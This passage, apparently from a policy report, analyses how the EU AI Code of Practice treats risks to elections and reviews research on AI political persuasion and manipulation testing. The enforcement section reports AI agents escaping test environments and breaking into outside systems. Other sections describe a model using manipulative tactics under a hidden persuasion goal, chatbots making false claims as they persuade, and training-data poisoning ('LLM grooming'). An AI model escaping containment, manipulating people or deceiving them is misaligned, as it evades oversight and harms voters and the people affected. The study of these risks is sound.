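Measure 2.1 of the Code requires every signatory to analyse four risks, even if it is convinced that its model poses none of them: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Only the description of harmful manipulation mentions democratic processes. That risk covers only strategic influence, so among the five test cases it applies to the persuasive chatbot and perhaps the partisan model, but not to the wrong voting deadline, which nobody intended, or the closing of news sites.

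A signatory must assess any other risk only if it finds that risk systemic. It first lists the risks that could stem from its model and might be systemic. It then examines their characteristics and decides which to treat as systemic.

Appendix 1.1 lists five broad types of risk for the company to consider: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The many examples under these types include democratic processes, freedom of expression and information, and false content, as well as concentration of power, economic security, public mental health and animal welfare.

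Signatories "will draw upon" these examples when they compile the list. This seems to require them to consider the examples, but not to keep them on the list. A company could therefore consider elections, rule them out and still comply fully, but it would have trouble showing that it had followed the Code if it had never considered them. A company might argue that drawing on a set of examples does not mean going through every one, but that reading would be strained for a risk as prominent as harm to democratic processes, which Recital 110 of the Act also mentions.

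When compiling the list, the company must take into account research and other general information, what it knows about its own model and similar ones, and past incidents and near misses. It must also consider relevant information from the AI Office and the scientific panel, whether sent directly or published. This gives the Office some influence over the list without any change to the Code. If the panel published a study showing that popular assistants mislead voters in several countries, every signatory would have to take the study into account in its next assessment. A signatory could still conclude that the risk was not systemic, but it would need a stronger argument than if the study did not exist.

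### How a provider decides that a risk is systemic

The analysis depends on Appendix 1.2, which repeats the three elements of Article 3(65) and calls them essential characteristics. The Code does not explain what makes a risk "specific" to high-impact capabilities, so each provider has to decide this for itself, even though lawyers disagree about it.

Appendix 1.2 also lists six contributing characteristics, which make a risk more likely to count:

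- It grows with the model's capabilities.
- It grows with the model's reach.
- It can materialise faster than anyone can respond.
- It can set off other risks or a chain reaction.
- It is difficult or impossible to reverse.
- A few people or events can cause disproportionate harm.

Reach therefore matters, though only as a contributing characteristic. Appendix 1.3 includes the number of people who use the model among the sources of systemic risk, and under the Code's recitals, signatories should extrapolate from current adoption rates when they identify risks. A provider therefore cannot ignore the size of its audience. But a risk that is large only because the audience is large still lacks an essential characteristic on the stricter readings of "specific".

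The same appendix lists a model's tendency to "hallucinate", to produce misinformation or to obscure where its information comes from, along with unreliable performance and discriminatory bias. It treats these as possible causes of systemic risk rather than as systemic risks themselves. An invented fact could contribute to a laboratory accident as well as to a lost vote, so a provider could examine hallucination only as a cause of laboratory accidents and never consider how false answers affect public debate.

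An AI assistant could give several million people the wrong deadline for registering to vote. Its provider would have to consider this risk because Appendix 1.1 mentions democratic processes and false content. The provider could easily identify the sources of the risk, since the model sometimes invents facts and has a great many users. The risk also has several contributing characteristics, because the error can spread within a day and someone who has missed an election cannot vote in it afterwards. But the risk must also be specific to high-impact capabilities. On that point, the provider can write that its new model makes fewer such mistakes than its old one and end the analysis, perhaps after only a page.

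A provider with a looser reading of "specific" would continue and test for the error. Two companies with nearly identical models could assess different risks and both claim to follow the Code. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories have set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code coherently. They could use it to agree on a common reading of "specific".

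The closing of news sites could fall under two headings in Appendix 1.1, freedom of information and economic security. The harm is slow, which weighs against treating it as a systemic risk, but a closed newsroom is difficult to bring back. The Code also lists interactions with other AI models among the sources of risk, so a provider should not analyse its model in isolation. However, the Code has no procedure for adding up harms to which several companies contribute, so a provider can still argue that its own share of the lost traffic is small.

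Where the meaning of Appendix 1 is in doubt, signatories commit to interpreting it in good faith, in light of the definition of systemic risk and the probability and severity of the harm. This gives some protection against a company that looks for the quickest way to rule out a risk, but it does not resolve an honest disagreement about the definition.

### Scenarios, tests and estimates

Once a provider has identified a risk as systemic, it must do nearly the same work on it as on the four specified risks. Under Measure 2.2, it develops scenarios of how the harm might occur. In a scenario about voting information, a government might change the registration rules a month before an election. The model learned the old rules in training, its search tool returns last year's page, and it gives people in one region the wrong date.

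The provider then gathers evidence that does not depend on the particular model. Samwald and colleagues suggest literature reviews, incident databases, interviews with experts, and surveys or consultations with ordinary people. The provider could consult an election authority or a newsroom, although the Code does not require it to consult any particular body.

Measure 3.2 requires providers to test the model using methods that are at least "state of the art", which the Code's glossary defines as going beyond accepted best practice. These can include sets of questions with known answers, simulations, attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and studies of how much the model helps a person do something harmful. Some tests must be open-ended, so that they can reveal problems nobody thought to look for.

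Testers must also reproduce the conditions in which people are likely to use the model. For example, a chatbot's answer about an election may depend more on its search tool than on what the model learned in training. A provider that planned to connect its model to the web could not satisfy the Code by testing the model alone. The model's provider is still responsible for the assessment, which must cover the products the provider can foresee.

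Under the Code, testers should also combine technical skill with knowledge of the subject, as indicated, for example, by a relevant doctorate or three years' work in the field. At least 20 working days is appropriate for most tests. Independent outside evaluators must normally take part, unless the company has searched properly and found nobody qualified, or the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed.

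That last exemption suits risks such as biological weapons better than it suits false information. To qualify, a model must score no higher than the earlier model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences. A model that knows less biology gives an attacker less help, but a weaker model may make more mistakes about voting rules. The exemption also fails if there are reasonable grounds to think the risk has materially increased, but someone has to notice the increase first, and a benchmark designed to detect dangerous skill will not reveal it.

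Using the test results, the provider models how its AI could lead to the harm and estimates the harm's probability and severity. The estimate can be a number, a range or a word such as "moderate", so providers can assess harms to democracy even though nobody can reliably put a figure in euros on a distorted election. This flexibility also makes a rating of "moderate" hard for outsiders to dispute.

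Monitoring continues after release. If the provider runs its own chatbot, it must monitor the model as part of that product. It can collect user complaints, talk regularly to affected groups, search social media for patterns of use, or analyse logs in ways that protect privacy. It must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, again with an exception for similarly safe models. For errors about elections, monitoring may well be more useful than testing before release, because electoral rules can change, candidates can withdraw and scandals can break after the tests are finished.

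### When a risk is acceptable

Measure 4.1 is the only place where the Code formally demands less for risks outside the four specified risks. For each specified risk, the provider must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier above the level the model has reached. A tier for cyber offence might begin when a model can break into a well-defended network without human help. The provider states in advance what protections it would need at each tier, and estimates when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far.

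For any other systemic risk, tiers remain the normal method, but the provider may choose different criteria if tiers are not suitable. Tiers will often be unsuitable because they are based on the assumption that danger rises with capability. The danger of false voting information depends instead on how often a model makes mistakes and how many people rely on its answers. The provider could instead set a maximum error rate for questions about voting rules in each EU language, and lower it as polling day approaches.

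Such a limit would be as measurable as any tier, but Measure 4.1 does not require criteria to be measurable. It calls for "appropriate" criteria and an explanation of why they keep the risk acceptable. A provider could commit to reviewing its model's answers about elections with experts before each major vote and acting on serious concerns. An auditor could check whether the review took place, but would have no fixed level against which to judge the result.

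| Stage | Four specified risks | Other risks |
|---|---|---|
| Entry into the assessment | Automatic | Only if the provider finds the risk systemic |
| Scenarios, tests and estimates | Required | Required once the provider has identified the risk |
| Test of acceptability | Measurable tiers | Measurable tiers, or other criteria if tiers are unsuitable |
| Forecast of when a model will pass the highest tier reached | Required | Required only if the provider uses tiers |
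| Report to the AI Office | Results for each risk | The search for such risks, and results for any that the provider found |

The larger difference is that identifying a risk as systemic can delay or prevent a model's release. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may go ahead with a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for uncertainty. Otherwise it must take measures such as adding safeguards or restricting the release, and then assess the model again. It may have to withdraw a model already on the market. A bad test result on false election information could therefore hold up a launch if the company classes that risk as systemic, but not otherwise. Because the company makes this classification itself, it has a commercial reason to decide that the risk is not systemic.

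The Code lets providers choose their safeguards. Its examples include filtering the training data, monitoring the model's inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse certain requests, and giving access to a few vetted users first. For questions about voting rules, a provider could train its chatbot to send people to the electoral authority's website. The safeguards must withstand attempts to get around them, which matters much more when a campaign wants to mass-produce propaganda than when a voter asks when the polls close.

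### Reports to the AI Office

A signatory records all this in a Model Report, which the AI Office should receive by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can send an interim version by then and the full report up to 15 working days later. Companies normally update the reports on their most capable models every six months. The Office receives the reports unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions.

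The report must justify the claim that the model's systemic risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which that justification would fail. It must include the results of the relevant tests, with at least five randomly chosen samples from each. Under Measure 7.3, the provider must also describe how it looked for risks of the types in Appendix 1.1. Even a provider that found no risks beyond the four specified ones must therefore describe its search to the AI Office.

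It is less clear how detailed the account must be. The measure calls for a description of the process but does not explicitly require the company to give reasons for each risk it rejected. If the company reports only that it considered the examples in Appendix 1.1 and found none of them systemic, the Office has to decide whether to ask for more. It can do so because signatories must keep a record of their key decisions.

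Another part of the report could help with the partisan model. Whichever risks it has identified, every signatory must specify the principles it intends its model to follow, how the model should weigh conflicting instructions, and the topics on which it should refuse. It must also provide the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation begins. This would reveal any instruction in the system prompt to favour one party, but not a bias that came from training.

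The public sees much less, because signatories publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove commercially sensitive details. Companies also publish material voluntarily. On 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI had set out how its safety, security and transparency work fits the Code. But if a public summary does not mention elections, a reader cannot tell whether the provider ignored them, considered and rejected them, or assessed them and left out the result.

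A company may also test its models for accuracy on elections or for political balance without classifying inaccuracy or bias as a systemic risk. The results can be valuable to voters and researchers, but they do not trigger the Code's obligations, such as the duty to hold back a model whose risk is unacceptable.

### Reporting incidents

A signatory's deadline for first reporting a serious incident depends on the kind of harm. The signatory has two days after learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death. It has 15 days for a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, the category most likely to cover harm to elections.

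That is slow for an election campaign. A company that learned of a false voting deadline two weeks before an election could report it the day after the vote and still meet the limit, although the general duty to report without undue delay should prevent this. National elections raise a further difficulty because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees the right to vote in European Parliament and municipal elections but has no equivalent article for national parliaments. A provider or its critics might have to rely on freedom of information instead.

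In their incident reports, signatories must trace the causes of the incident, including the model's output and any safeguard that failed, and they must submit a final version within 60 days of resolving the problem. They must then take incidents and near misses into account when they next compile their list of risks. An error that misled voters in one country would therefore be evidence in the assessment of the next model, even if the company had previously ruled out that risk.

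### How the compulsory list shrank

The Code's first draft, from November 2024, explicitly included election interference in its compulsory list of systemic risks. The list had six entries: cyber offence, CBRN weapons, loss of control, the automation of AI research, large-scale discrimination, and persuasion and manipulation. The last entry included large-scale disinformation and misinformation, and gave election interference and a loss of trust in the media as examples. It would have covered most of the harms to information in dispute today.

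The December 2024 draft kept large-scale discrimination on the list but narrowed the other entry to large-scale, harmful manipulation. It still gave election interference as an example of what such manipulation could lead to, but a chatbot that misinforms voters by mistake no longer clearly fit any entry on the list.

In March 2025 the third draft cut the compulsory list to the current four risks. Discrimination moved to a second, optional list, along with other threats to fundamental rights and to democratic processes. This draft prompted the letter from the Act's negotiators.

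The drafters made the list optional because they thought other laws fit these risks better. This reasoning has some merit, since EU law already deals with discrimination, personal data and online platforms, and the bodies that enforce those laws know the subjects. A company that builds models is also badly placed to judge what counts as a fair election in 27 countries. The drafters needed companies to sign the Code voluntarily, and a long list of loosely defined social harms might have led to shallow assessments of all of them.

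But the existence of another law does not show that a risk falls outside Article 55. Several laws can address the same danger at different points, and the Code describes its safety chapter as complemented by other EU law. The argument also depends on the other laws being in force, and lawmakers have since postponed one of them, the AI Act's own regime for high-risk systems.

Civil society groups objected that the change left the protection of fundamental rights to companies' goodwill. Reporters Without Borders, which had taken part in the drafting, withdrew in April 2025 because it thought the Code neglected the right to reliable information. It wanted AI companies to be accountable for their products' effects on news, and a list of optional considerations did little to achieve this.

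The final text of July 2025 partly addressed the critics' concerns. It still specifies only four risks, but signatories must now draw on the wider list and describe to the AI Office how they searched for risks. Analysing risks to democratic processes is therefore no longer entirely optional. However, each company still decides whether to treat those risks as systemic, which was the main thing the critics had wanted to change.

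### Companies inside and outside the Code

Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM. The list has since changed, and in September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 signatories of the whole Code, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the French company Mistral AI.

Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter. It must show in another way that it complies with the transparency and copyright rules, but it has made the same commitments on systemic risk as OpenAI and Google. This matters somewhat for public debate because xAI's chatbot, Grok, is built into the social network X.

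Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code, which it said created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. It is still not on the Commission's list of signatories, and neither are the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. Meta is one of the companies with the easiest access to European voters, because its assistant is available in WhatsApp and Instagram.

Companies that do not sign the Code are still bound by Article 55. The Commission's guidelines suggest that they compare their own measures with those in the Code, so they will probably need to assess at least the four specified risks too.

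Not signing the Code does not reduce what a provider has to do about elections. A non-signatory has no Appendix 1.1 to draw on and no agreed procedure for ruling a risk out. If the Commission took the view that Article 3(65) covers large-scale false information, a non-signatory that had never examined the question would have little to show in its defence, whereas a signatory could at least produce the analysis that led it to a different answer. Signing does not give complete protection, because the opening of the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

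### What the AI Office has asked so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, which Henna Virkkunen described in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The office asked developers of some of the most advanced models how they protect their models against theft, what access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. Not every provider received these questions, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright.

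Virkkunen did not mention elections or the reliability of information. The question about monitoring comes closest to these topics, since a company that watches how people use its model should notice if many of them ask it how to vote, though it may not check the model's answers.

A company that ignores a request can expect a second one, and a fine if it fails to answer that. In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier publicly warned that the Commission could use its power to recall models in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). He was responding to a series of incidents in which AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into outside computer systems.

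These incidents have dominated enforcement since. During the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The AI Act scientific panel contributed questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The companies had to describe every case in which a model broke out of containment, say whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had changed in their risk assessments.

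The Commission's legal position in these cases is uncertain, because lawyers argue that the Act exempts research and testing before release. Harm to voters would rarely raise that problem, since it comes mostly from products already on the market, where the Office's powers are clearest. But the Office's small team is already occupied with loss of control, and Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has criticised even that enforcement as inadequate (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). The Office is unlikely to spend much time on risks that providers have ruled out.

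Outsiders can still report such risks to the AI Office. Mätzler reports that the Office has opened a complaint tool, a channel for companies that build on other companies' models, and a channel for whistleblowers. The whistleblower channel may offer the best chance of discovering a deliberate political lean, since employees could know of an instruction that no outside test would prove.

The scientific panel may also lead the Office to consider a wider range of risks. At its meeting on 23 November 2026, the panel discussed its first work on evaluations, cyber risk, CBRN weapons, loss of control, and what the European Commission called "harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks". The Commission did not define "socio-technical risks", a term that usually refers to harms that arise from how people and institutions use a technology. Unreliable answers and the loss of news outlets would both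 fit that description. If the panel publishes findings on either, signatories will have to consider them under Measure 2.1 when they next decide which risks to assess.

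## Deliberate manipulation of voters and public opinion

Deliberate manipulation is the only harm to democracy that signatories of the Code cannot exclude from their assessments. It is less clear how much the Code's definition of manipulation covers, how well AI persuades people outside experiments, and whether the most advanced models are much more persuasive than others.

### The definition in Appendix 1.4

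Samwald and colleagues define harmful manipulation as risks from "enabling the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". The targets they describe are large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, and the means are persuasion, deception and personalised targeting.

"Strategic" implies that someone is pursuing an aim, which rules out unplanned errors. "Enabling" is a better fit when a campaign or foreign government uses the model than when a provider tilts its own model towards one party. Excluding the provider would still be odd, since it would be deliberately using its model to distort the beliefs of a large population.

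"Distortion" is harder to pin down. Persuasion is one of the listed means, so a manipulator need not lie. But a voter who changes her mind after hearing good arguments does not have distorted beliefs in any ordinary sense. The Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion by the process used to influence someone. Rational persuasion offers reasons and evidence that a person can examine, while manipulation gets around the person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. On the study's reading, the Code instead defines manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes.

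A chatbot that changes a million votes with accurate and relevant arguments does not manipulate anyone under Google DeepMind's definition, but it might under the Code if a campaign had chosen the facts to leave a false overall impression. Every campaign selects its facts, and the Code does not explain when this becomes distortion.

The Code also gives no number for a "large population". A national electorate surely qualifies, but a few thousand voters in a marginal constituency may not, even if they decide who governs. For high-stakes decision-makers, targeting one person is enough, and an official who must decide whether to annul a vote would be an obvious target.

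The definition includes "significantly enhancing" someone's capabilities for persuasion, deception and personalised targeting, so the baseline is what a manipulator could do without the model, for instance with advertisements or paid canvassers. Samwald and colleagues draw attention "particularly" to conversations of several turns and to influence that people are unaware of or cannot reasonably detect. The word "particularly" suggests that these are typical cases rather than conditions, so a single message that openly comes from an AI could still count.

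The Code's definition also excludes a political lean that nobody intended and the manipulation of one ordinary person, such as a pensioner whom a fraudster talks out of her savings. It covers a forged recording of a candidate, because the recording deceives a large population, but a provider has to assess that risk only if its own systemic-risk model gives the forger significant help. The separate ban in Article 5 of the AI Act is narrower than the Code's definition in one respect, because it covers only manipulative practices that cause significant harm or are likely to.

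### How far a conversation moves opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, published in *Science* in December 2025) reports the largest experiments, with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 models instructed to persuade them, and then rated the statement again. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

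The average version of the chatbot moved opinions by 9.4 points. When the researchers combined the most effective model, training and instructions, they estimated an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. Conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, which supports the Code's emphasis on multi-turn exchanges. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained 36 to 42 percent of the initial change.

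Opinions about well-known candidates moved much less. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes the design of experiments that Lin and colleagues published in *Nature* the same month. In the United States, before the 2024 election, about 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, Harris voters moved almost four points towards Trump on a 100-point scale, and Trump voters moved about 2.3 points towards Harris. About a third of the effect remained a month later. The conversations seldom changed how people planned to vote.

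The effects were larger where opinions were presumably less fixed. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, a chatbot moved people about ten points towards the candidate they had opposed. Chatbot conversations about a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs also shifted opinions by ten points or more. The Polish experiment deserves some extra weight here because it is the only persuasion experiment in this section that took place in an EU country.

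Campaigns already have other ways to persuade, so a shift in opinion does not by itself show that a model enhances anyone's capabilities. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared conversations with AI to campaign advertisements, using 19,145 participants across two experiments. The conversations raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state college fees by about 20 percentage points, while a video by a human advocate raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.6 and 5.9, though the researchers took the second figure from an earlier study and adjusted it to fit the new sample.

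The comparison somewhat favors the chatbot. The video lasted a minute at most, while the typical conversation included seven turns and more than 600 words from the model. A voter who reads all that gives the campaign far more attention than one who watches an advertisement.

Professional persuaders are a harder test for AI than ordinary people are. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several advanced models with ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had paid time to research them and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the canvassers moved them by 6.9. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 5.9 points more than the canvassers did. No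 human persuader in the paper's first two studies had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

The AI's advantage seems to come from writing more and faster, not from special insight into people. It replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. A campaign has no reason to impose that limit, so the advantage is real in practice.

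Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants in these experiments whether they were talking to a person or a machine. In the experiments by Lin and colleagues, participants knew that an AI would try to persuade them, and it still had an effect (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). In research on labels, messages have been no less persuasive when readers were told that an AI wrote them. Disclosure therefore looks like a weak safeguard against changes of opinion, although hidden influence is worse for a voter's autonomy.

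The effects fade within months. In September 2026 the same researchers contacted their participants again, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had become too small to detect. A conversation in the last week of a campaign is therefore much more dangerous than one months earlier, unless people keep talking to the same chatbot. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or add to it.

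### From opinions to actions

Elections depend on what people do, which their opinions predict poorly. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models try to persuade 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform. People counted as having signed only if they submitted a form with their name and email address on a separate website. The conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

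In the first experiment, the chatbot's effect on opinions was almost unrelated to its effect on signatures, with a correlation of 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and approach. Factual argument was the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting people to sign. The chatbot mostly changed the opinions of people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already had.

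This suggests that campaigns could also use persuasive AI to get sympathisers to the polls. The Code's definition of harmful manipulation covers behaviour as well as beliefs, so it can include influence on turnout. But reminding supporters to vote distorts nothing, and a provider would need to find some further feature, such as false urgency or invented threats, before calling it harmful manipulation. The petition result may also not carry over to voting, because signing a petition online takes less effort and the participants were paid for their time.

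The results for donations were similar. In the study with professional persuaders, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had worked for the charity raised it by less than 7 pence. About four and a half months later, when participants received another £1, neither effect was detectable.

### Persuasion and accuracy

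In the 2025 experiments, fact-checking software rated 81 percent of the chatbots' claims as accurate. The researchers validated the software against professional fact-checkers. Accuracy fell as the models became more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues instructed a version of GPT-4o to argue with facts and evidence, the accurate share of its claims dropped from 78 to 62 percent. In the most persuasive combination they examined, the chatbot made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and nearly 30 percent of them were inaccurate.

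False claims seem to be a by-product rather than the source of the persuasion. When the researchers told a model in one test to use fabricated information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on both the *Science* and *Nature* papers, told Science News that a chatbot that needs a huge number of facts will run out of good ones.

People's own judgment gives them little protection against false claims. In the 2026 experiments with expert persuaders, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether people felt that their conversation partner had made things up. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Lin and colleagues also found, in all three countries, that chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-wing ones,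 despite instructions to stick to facts. If rival parties used the same model in the same way, some voters would therefore receive less accurate information than others.

Studies disagree on whether chatbots persuade mainly through facts. Chen and colleagues gave their models the same instruction to use information and found no overall gain in persuasion. The instruction made Claude and Grok more persuasive but nearly halved GPT-5's effect. Across 4,790 conversations, those with more named sources and numbers were no more persuasive, but those in which the chatbot urged people to act were much more persuasive. The researchers did not assign these tactics at random, so a chatbot may have started urging action once a person seemed receptive.

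Accuracy and manipulation are separate problems for a provider. A more truthful model would misinform fewer voters, but it might persuade them just as well. If a provider reported improved accuracy as its safeguard against harmful manipulation, it would still not have addressed campaigns that use selected true facts.

### Whether persuasion grows with capability

On the level reading of Article 3(65), a risk is systemic only if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models. The best evidence on this comes from the 2025 experiments in which Hackenburg and colleagues gave identical conversational training to open models of very different sizes. The larger models were more persuasive, and a model's effect on opinions grew by about 1.8 points with every tenfold increase in the computing power behind it.

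Among finished commercial models, which also differ in other ways, the relationship almost disappeared. The estimate was 0.3 points for each tenfold increase, with a margin of error that included zero. Two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers believed to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained the later one differently after its basic training. The researchers predict a smaller gain than that from a model with a hundred times the computing power of 2025's frontier models. Personalisation, which the Code names as a means of manipulation, added less than half a point on average.

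The researchers also made a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, as persuasive as an earlier version of GPT-4o. They had it write at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive. This raised its effect from about six points to nine. The second model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on more than 56,000 conversations, so the gain depended on a large model. That weakens an argument a developer of large models could base on the result, that manipulation is not specific to high-impact capabilities because anybody can download a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B.

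Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive. Their main evidence is that an earlier experiment with an older model found no difference between AI and human campaign messages, while the newer models clearly beat the advertisements. This is suggestive, but Grok 4, which had excellent scores on difficult academic tests, was the least persuasive model in both experiments. They also changed the design between the two experiments, so the results can't be used to compare one generation cleanly with the next.

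Persuasiveness probably rises with capability, but fairly slowly, and a developer's training choices can outweigh the effect of capability. Under the level reading, the legal case for treating manipulation as a systemic risk is therefore sound but weaker than the case for biological weapons or cyberattacks. Two considerations strengthen this case. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by what a model can do, not by its size, so persuasiveness that a provider adds in later training is still a capability of its model. The ability to produce hundreds of relevant words in a second, with dozens of plausible claims in a conversation, may also be more common in advanced models, though not exclusive to them.

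The evidence matters most to a company outside the Code, such as Meta, which could try to argue that Article 55 does not cover manipulation. It also affects how signatories define their risk tiers. Both versions of GPT-4o would have fallen in the same tier if tiers were based on computing power. Providers need to measure persuasion directly, and to measure it again when they retrain a model without making it larger.

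### Elections and influence operations

Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, who study news and misinformation, are among those who think fears about AI and elections are exaggerated. They argue that manipulative content does little harm unless it reaches people who want it, and that even then it rarely changes their minds. AI makes such content cheaper to produce, but in their view production was never the main obstacle to manipulating voters.

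Research on campaigns strongly supports this argument. Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising changes vote choice by less than one percentage point. Hackenburg and colleagues, who have done much of the research showing that AI can persuade people, also accept much of the argument. They point out that messages differ far more in how many people see them than in how well they persuade, and that few people outside a paid survey will spend 15 minutes debating policy with a stranger.

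An advertisement can win more votes than a more persuasive chatbot if it reaches enough people. In an invented example, a campaign's chatbot talks to 50,000 people and changes the votes of 2% of them, which gains the campaign 1,000 votes. An advertisement seen by five million people gains 5,000 votes if it sways only 0.1% of them, even though the chatbot is 20 times as persuasive per person.

One reply is that some chatbots already have an audience. Hundreds of millions of people use general-purpose assistants every week, and some of them ask about politics. A provider that biased its model, or an outsider who managed to influence it, would reach these users without having to find them first, as a campaign must. The sceptics' point about demand is also weaker here, because these users have chosen to ask.

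It is much less certain how much an ordinary assistant sways people when nobody has told it to. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) notes that earlier research mostly gave models explicit instructions to persuade and neglected everyday conversations. The large effects in the experiments above therefore show what a model can do for a manipulator, not what happens when someone asks it to explain a party's tax plans.

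Another reply is that manipulation can affect an outcome without swaying many people. A thousand votes can decide a close race, and manipulating a single judge or minister doesn't require a large audience. However, experiments on members of the public are weak evidence of how judges and ministers would respond, since these officials have advisers and expect to be lobbied.

Political campaigns and covert influence operations have begun to use AI for two-way text conversations with the public, according to reports that Hackenburg and colleagues collected. Their sources include a case study of a Wisconsin Supreme Court election and a misuse report that Anthropic published in September 2026. In April, *Cooperate to detect ‘LLM grooming,’ EU official tells AI companies* (Bertuzzi, 2026) described a new report that Russia and China were increasingly using AI to manipulate information. One of their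 methods, known as "LLM grooming", is to pollute the data that companies use to train their models. The EU official Chiara Zannini urged AI companies to work together to detect it.

Grooming fits the Code's definition rather well because a foreign government pursues a plan that targets everyone who uses the chatbot, and they cannot reasonably detect the influence. Unlike ordinary misuse, grooming does not require an account with the provider, so the provider cannot stop it by banning customers. Instead, the provider has to examine its training data and the sources that its search tool retrieves.

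These reports show that governments and campaigns use the technology, but they are not evidence that it has changed the result of an election. To measure that, a researcher would have to compare voters whom an operation reached with similar voters whom it did not, and covert operators do not disclose whom they reached. The experiments measure effects precisely, but in conditions that a real campaign would struggle to reproduce. The sceptics are probably right that AI persuasion has not transformed elections so far. Their case is weaker as a forecast, because it depends on how people use chatbots, which is changing quickly.

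### Testing a model for manipulation

A provider has to estimate this risk before releasing a model. The most detailed public account of how a company does this is a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues, which explains the methods behind the manipulation results for Gemini 3 Pro. They ran nine experiments covering public policy, investments and health, with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India.

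In the policy experiments, participants first stated their view of a proposal. One group then read cards with arguments that favoured one side. A second group talked to the model, which had a hidden goal of changing their view and was told to use manipulative tactics. A third group talked to a model that had the same hidden goal but was not told to manipulate, and was told not to deceive. Afterwards, participants gave their view again and could sign a petition or donate part of their payment to the cause. The petitions and charities were fictitious, which the researchers explained at the end.

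The researchers measured *efficacy*, which is how often people changed their beliefs or acted, and *propensity*, which is how often the model used any of eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and invented urgency. Another AI model counted these tactics, after the researchers had checked its judgements against human ones.

The model used at least one of the tactics in 30.3 percent of its replies when it was instructed to manipulate, and still did so in 8.8 percent when it was instructed to be honest. Both versions changed more opinions on policy than the cards did. They were about equally effective, and the researchers found no significant difference between them.

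Manipulation is difficult to measure with a quick test. A company can automatically count a model's manipulative phrases before release, but this does not measure how many people change their minds. Experiments with people do, but they cannot separate manipulation from honest persuasion, because participants also change their minds when they hear a good argument. Akbulut and colleagues recommend measuring both the manipulative phrases and their effect on people. They also found more manipulative tactics when they replaced the participants with simulated ones, so simulations are not a reliable substitute.

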